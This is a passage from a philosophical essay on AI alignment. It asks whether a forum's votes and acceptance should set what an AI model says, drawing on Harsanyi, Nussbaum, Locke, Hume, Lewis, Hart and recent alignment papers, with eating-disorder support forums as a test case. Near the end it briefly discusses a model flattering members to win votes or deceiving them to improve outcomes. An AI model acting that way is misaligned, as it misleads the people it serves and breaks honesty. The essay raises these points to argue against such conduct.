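John Harsanyi gave a famous argument for adding people's preferences together, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out because many AI researchers rely on it. Suppose that every member of a group, and whoever decides for the group, satisfies the standard axioms for choosing under uncertainty, and that they all have the same beliefs about the world. Suppose also that when all the members prefer x to y, the person who decides does too. Her utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

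$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which member she would be should consider herself equally likely to be any of them.

Harsanyi's theorem covers how to combine preferences, but not which ones to include. Suppose 60 regulars would each gain 1 point from seeing a clumsy newcomer mocked, and he would lose 40. With equal weights, the sum is +20, so the forum ought to mock him. Harsanyi rejected results like this, and in a 1977 essay he excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Without the regulars' 60 points, the sum is −40, so the forum should leave the newcomer alone. Philosophers call such exclusion "laundering preferences".

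One can object that the regulars' enjoyment is as real as any other. If the aim is to give people what they want, discarding a preference because of its content brings in a moral standard that didn't come from anybody's preferences. Harsanyi replied that we count people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards the regulars gives us no reason to help them hurt somebody else.

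That seems right, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to rely on acceptance alone. If goodwill gives preferences their weight, then a preference doesn't have a claim to be followed just because somebody has it, or because 60 people do.

Laundering is also hard to do, because votes don't record motives. A member who upvotes a savage reply to a dangerous canning recipe may enjoy the cruelty or may want other readers to see the warning. A forum could find out which by posting the same warning without the insult and seeing whether she likes it as much.

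Preferences about other people can cause trouble even when they aren't malicious. Gabriel points out that many people have preferences about strangers' sexuality or private behaviour. If those preferences counted automatically, a large enough majority could restrict how other people live just by disapproving of it.

### Preferences that fit poor options

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to describe adaptive preferences, which adjust to what a person can get. The fox comes to want the grapes less without noticing, and only because they are out of reach, unlike somebody who deliberately trains herself to live simply. His contentment would therefore be an odd reason not to help him reach them.

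Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a labourer at a brick kiln in southern India who spent decades carrying bricks for less pay than men, with no prospect of promotion, and seemed to accept this as how things were. Nussbaum concluded that we should judge a society by what people are able to do and be, such as living in good health or getting an education, and not by whether they complain. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's similar point that people who have known little but misfortune may reconcile themselves to it more easily than others would.

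Comfortable outsiders risk dismissing whatever deprived people choose. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader warned against treating deprived people as incapable of judging for themselves. A woman who lets her husband eat first may understand the custom and dislike it, but follow it because she has judged that she needs his goodwill for something that matters more to her.

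A defender of the test can reply that it need not override anybody. We can improve the options and then ask again, which is close to Khader's advice that development workers deliberate with the people they want to help. If Jayamma takes a better job as soon as the kiln offers one, her earlier acceptance reflected the options she had. If she turns it down, the outsiders have to consider that they misunderstood her, or that her habit of wanting little has outlasted its cause.

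Forums can run the same kind of trial. Members who have only received curt answers may upvote curt answers and say they like them. If a few experts answered patiently for a couple of months, the moderators could see whether the members' tastes depended on what they were used to.

### Support communities for people with eating disorders

The support communities where Gerard and Volkova tried their method are hard cases for all three tests. Suppose a member writes that she is dreading a medical appointment and may cancel it, and she gets three replies.

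- The first is very warm and tells her that doctors never understand, but everybody here does.
- The second reads like a leaflet and tells her to attend all her appointments.
- The third comes from someone who was terrified before her own appointment. She offers to help write down what to say, and urges her to go.

Members might like the first reply best. Many of them will have felt dismissed by someone who didn't understand, and the reply makes them feel less alone. Their approval would be sincere, and the comfort and belonging it reflects are valuable, but the reply would also make a sick person more likely to go without care.

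An outsider with a checklist might choose the second reply because it contains no bad advice. But a frightened reader who feels lectured may close the page and cancel anyway. The third reply is probably the best, though seeing why takes some knowledge of the illness from the inside.

Full information doesn't determine whether clinicians or members are the better judges, because clinicians know more about the medical risks while members know more about what someone in that state can bear to read. An illness can also shape what a person wants even when she knows all the facts about it, so telling her more may not change her preference.

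Excluding antisocial preferences does nothing here, because nobody means any harm. The voters who favour the first reply are being kind.

Members may well have adapted their preferences to their circumstances. If the nearest clinic has a long waiting list, a member may come to prefer the forum to treatment because the forum is available to her. But Khader's warning applies too, since the clinic may have treated her badly and her distrust of it may be justified.

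Outsiders can also err in the other direction. A moderator who doesn't know the community might remove a frank post about a relapse, or a dark joke, because it looks like encouragement, when the member posted it to admit she needed help. Gerard and Volkova cite earlier studies in which off-the-shelf language models produced replies that members of such communities found inauthentic or harmful.

A sensible compromise is to let members decide on tone, vocabulary and what sounds respectful, since they are the best judges of these. Medical knowledge should limit what any reply may encourage, however popular the reply is. People who recovered and left no longer vote, but they would be worth asking about both, since they know the community and can say whether it helped.

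Gerard and Volkova partly address this. They recommend consulting the people affected before using the method in a mental health forum, letting members opt out where possible, watching for changes over time and keeping humans in charge where the stakes are high. But the density score cannot incorporate a clinician's objection, so someone has to filter the data beforehand or restrict the model's output afterwards.

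### Whether staying amounts to consent

Even when a compromise is good, it may be unclear who has the authority to impose it. A platform might claim that its members agreed to the community's norms by taking part.

John Locke made this kind of argument about governments in his *Second Treatise* (1689). Few people expressly agree to obey a government. Locke held that the rest consent tacitly by enjoying its protection, and that owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or travelling on its roads is enough.

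Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving his country. He thought that saying the peasant consents to his government by staying is like saying that a man accepts a ship's captain as his master by remaining on board, when he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

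To see how this applies to forums, let v be what a member gets from a forum apart from some norm she dislikes, d how much the norm bothers her, and w the value of her best alternative. She stays if

$$v - d \ge w, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad d \le v - w$$

The more a person depends on a community, the less we learn from her staying. For a member of a cooking forum, v might be 10 and w might be 9, because there are many other cooking forums. If she stays, the norm makes her worse off by at most 1, so Locke's argument has some force. Someone whose only friends are in a support community might have a v of 10 and a w of 1. She would stay even if the norm made her worse off by 9.

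A defender of Locke could point out that forum members, unlike Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard asleep, chose to join and could have read the rules first. That choice gives moderators some authority to enforce the rules that members knew about when they joined. But norms change after people join, and someone who joins a support community in the middle of a crisis is hardly comparing alternatives.

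Platforms can make staying better evidence of what members prefer by making it easier to leave. A member loses less by leaving if she can take her posts and contacts with her, or if dissatisfied members can set up a rival forum. A regular vote on the rules also helps, because it lets members object without leaving.

None of this applies to people outside the forum, such as someone who never joined it but years later asks a chatbot for advice and gets an answer shaped by the forum's old replies.

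### Where acceptance helps make a reply right

So far, acceptance has been at best evidence that a reply is good, but for some questions it also helps determine which reply is good. An Australian tablespoon holds 20 millilitres and an American one about 15. If a recipe on a forum calls for two tablespoons of vinegar, the right amount depends on what the forum's members mean by "tablespoon", which their usage settles.

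Suppose a recipe writer succeeds if her reader measures the amount she intended. A share q of readers uses the Australian tablespoon and the rest use the American one. Writing for the Australian tablespoon succeeds with probability q and writing for the American one with probability 1 − q, so she should choose the Australian one whenever q is more than one half. Each accepted recipe that uses it gives the next reader more reason to expect it, which raises q. Acceptance can therefore change which way of writing a recipe is correct, though it has no effect on facts such as whether a toxin survives reheating.

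David Lewis explained how such practices work in *Convention* (1969). Roughly, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if members conform to it, expect one another to conform, and prefer to conform if the others do, although another regularity could have served instead. When a telephone call is cut off, for example, both people want exactly one of them to ring back, but it makes little difference which one does, as long as both expect the same thing. If a town's custom is that the original caller rings back, the original caller there should do so only because it is the custom.

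The case for the acceptance-preference correspondence is strongest in matters of convention. A newcomer who follows what the community has accepted is usually doing what members want and also what she ought to do there. For example, if a forum uses a larger tablespoon than Americans do, someone who says the forum is wrong for that reason has misunderstood the question, which is about the forum's own convention.

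Members of a community can do something regularly without treating it as a standard. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart compared two ways of seeing a red traffic light. An observer who has only counted cars treats the light as a sign that cars will probably stop, much as clouds are a sign of rain. Drivers treat it as a reason to stop, and they criticise people who don't. Hart called the drivers' view the internal point of view.

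Like Hart's observer, a measure such as acceptance density records only regularities in behaviour. Members may post mostly on Sundays out of habit, and nobody will scold one who posts on a Tuesday. But when members correct newcomers' use of tablespoons and the newcomers apologise, they are treating the usage as a rule. To tell habits from rules, a researcher has to read the corrections and apologies as well as count the replies, and keep in mind that people sometimes enforce norms because they misjudge what others want.

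A rule may be bad even if everyone sincerely upholds it. Hart insisted that whether a law exists is a separate question from whether it is a good law, so it helps to ask what kind of question a reply answers.

| Kind of question | Example | What acceptance contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Convention | Which tablespoon a recipe means | It helps make one answer right |
| Taste | Whether to add a joke to the instructions | It is evidence of what members enjoy, but one asker may want something else |
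| Fact | Whether vegetables left out overnight are safe | Nothing by itself, though votes from people who know the subject are evidence |
| Harm to outsiders | Whether to post directions to wild garlic on someone's farm | It doesn't make the reply permissible, because the farmer had no vote |

A single reply can involve all four. Someone recommending an enzyme for raspberries might give the quantity in tablespoons, joke about the stains, claim that the enzyme works and suggest pouring the leftovers into the nearest stream. Members can have authority over the use of tablespoons, provide evidence about whether the joke is acceptable and be wrong about whether the enzyme works, but they have no right to decide whether the leftovers go into the stream. One vote or density score for the whole reply can't separate these judgments, so a model trained on it may learn the bad advice along with the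 local usage.

### What AI systems should follow

Gabriel considers six things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, her intentions, her revealed preferences, the preferences she would have if informed, her interests, and values. He argues that we cannot learn what we ought to do by studying what people do or believe, because people can be mistaken. AI therefore "cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices". A person's interests are a better guide, since following them at least rules out helping her harm herself, but stealing might be in her interest.

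He settles on values, in the form of moral principles that also leave room for what people ask for and what is good for them. Because people disagree about morality, he wants a fair process for choosing principles that people with different beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than an attempt to find the true moral theory and program it in.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is too vague to use. It proposes defining them as criteria people use in choosing that aren't merely means to something else. A researcher could then ask a forum member to describe a choice she based on her values, such as upvoting a long answer because it was honest about what its author didn't know. Her reason would be more useful than her vote because it also applies to replies she has never seen.

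Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject what they call the preferentist approach, which defines an aligned system as one that satisfies people's preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful as information about those things but shouldn't be the target. When a company pays people to compare two answers, it usually asks which is more helpful or less harmful. The raters then judge how well each answer meets a standard, and that standard may have little to do with what they would like to read themselves.

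In their view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its role, and everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate those standards. Most users might enjoy a model that can reproduce copyrighted stories, but the copyright holders could reasonably demand a veto. When annotators disagree about whether something is harmful, it may be right to give more weight to those it would harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. For a support forum, this would mean asking clinicians and former members what a good helper does, and using the forum's votes mainly to learn how to word replies.

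People may never agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a system could follow standards people would agree to if they negotiated, and that groups can run separate systems as long as nobody else is harmed. Where others would be harmed, they hope for at least minimal safety standards. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) adds that systems short of time or computing power could approximate the agreement people would reach. But an imagined agreement is easier to get wrong than a real one, and a developer who guesses what members of a support community would have agreed to is again judging them from outside.

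Kazeev and Phan (2026) raise a different worry in *Position*, that a fair negotiation among people with bad values may simply endorse those values. They want every agreement to meet fixed minimum standards. A system should try to solve the user's actual problem within the limits of accuracy, honesty and respect for the law. Communities can then decide language, tone, conventions and the many trade-offs that don't violate these standards.

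Kazeev and Phan treat honesty as a limit rather than one benefit among others, because a system that only pursued good outcomes would learn to lie. For example, exaggerating how well a treatment works can make patients more likely to stick to it. They would forbid a model in a support forum from flattering members to win votes, and from deceiving members to improve their health.

Kazeev and Phan's minimum standard is strongest on matters of fact, where one can check a model's claims without asking whether anybody liked them. Respect for the law is a weaker standard, because laws can be unjust. Kazeev and Phan reply that they value predictable and impartial rules, not every statute, but someone still has to decide which laws deserve respect. In practice, they are closer to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues than they sound, since both would let a community choose its own tablespoon measure but not vote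 on what is safe to eat.

All these proposals also have to allow for changes in people's preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through using AI systems. A developer who checks only whether users are satisfied therefore can't tell whether a system respects what they want or has taught them to want what it provides.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this process. Each person has values V, and her AI assistant has a picture of them, M, based on her past. Conditions in society favour some values E. Leaving out random changes and the influence of friends, the two update as follows:

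$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha\,(M_t - V_t) + \ell\,(E_t - V_t), \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t + \lambda\,(V_t - M_t)$$

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her, ℓ is how fast she learns from experience, and λ is how fast the assistant updates.

Suppose V and M both start at 0, and E jumps to 1 because, say, doctors discover that some old advice is harmful. With ℓ at 0.1 and no assistant, she covers 65% of the distance in ten rounds. With an assistant that has an α of 0.4 and a λ of 0.05, she covers only 24%, because the assistant keeps pulling her toward what she used to think. A model trained on a forum's old replies could slow a whole community in the same way, unless somebody keeps retraining it on new ones.

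The model scores values by how well they fit current conditions. A member who resists a cruel but well-established norm therefore counts as badly adapted, even if she is right. Tomašev and colleagues say that they make no ethical claims and that resisting society can be a moral necessity.
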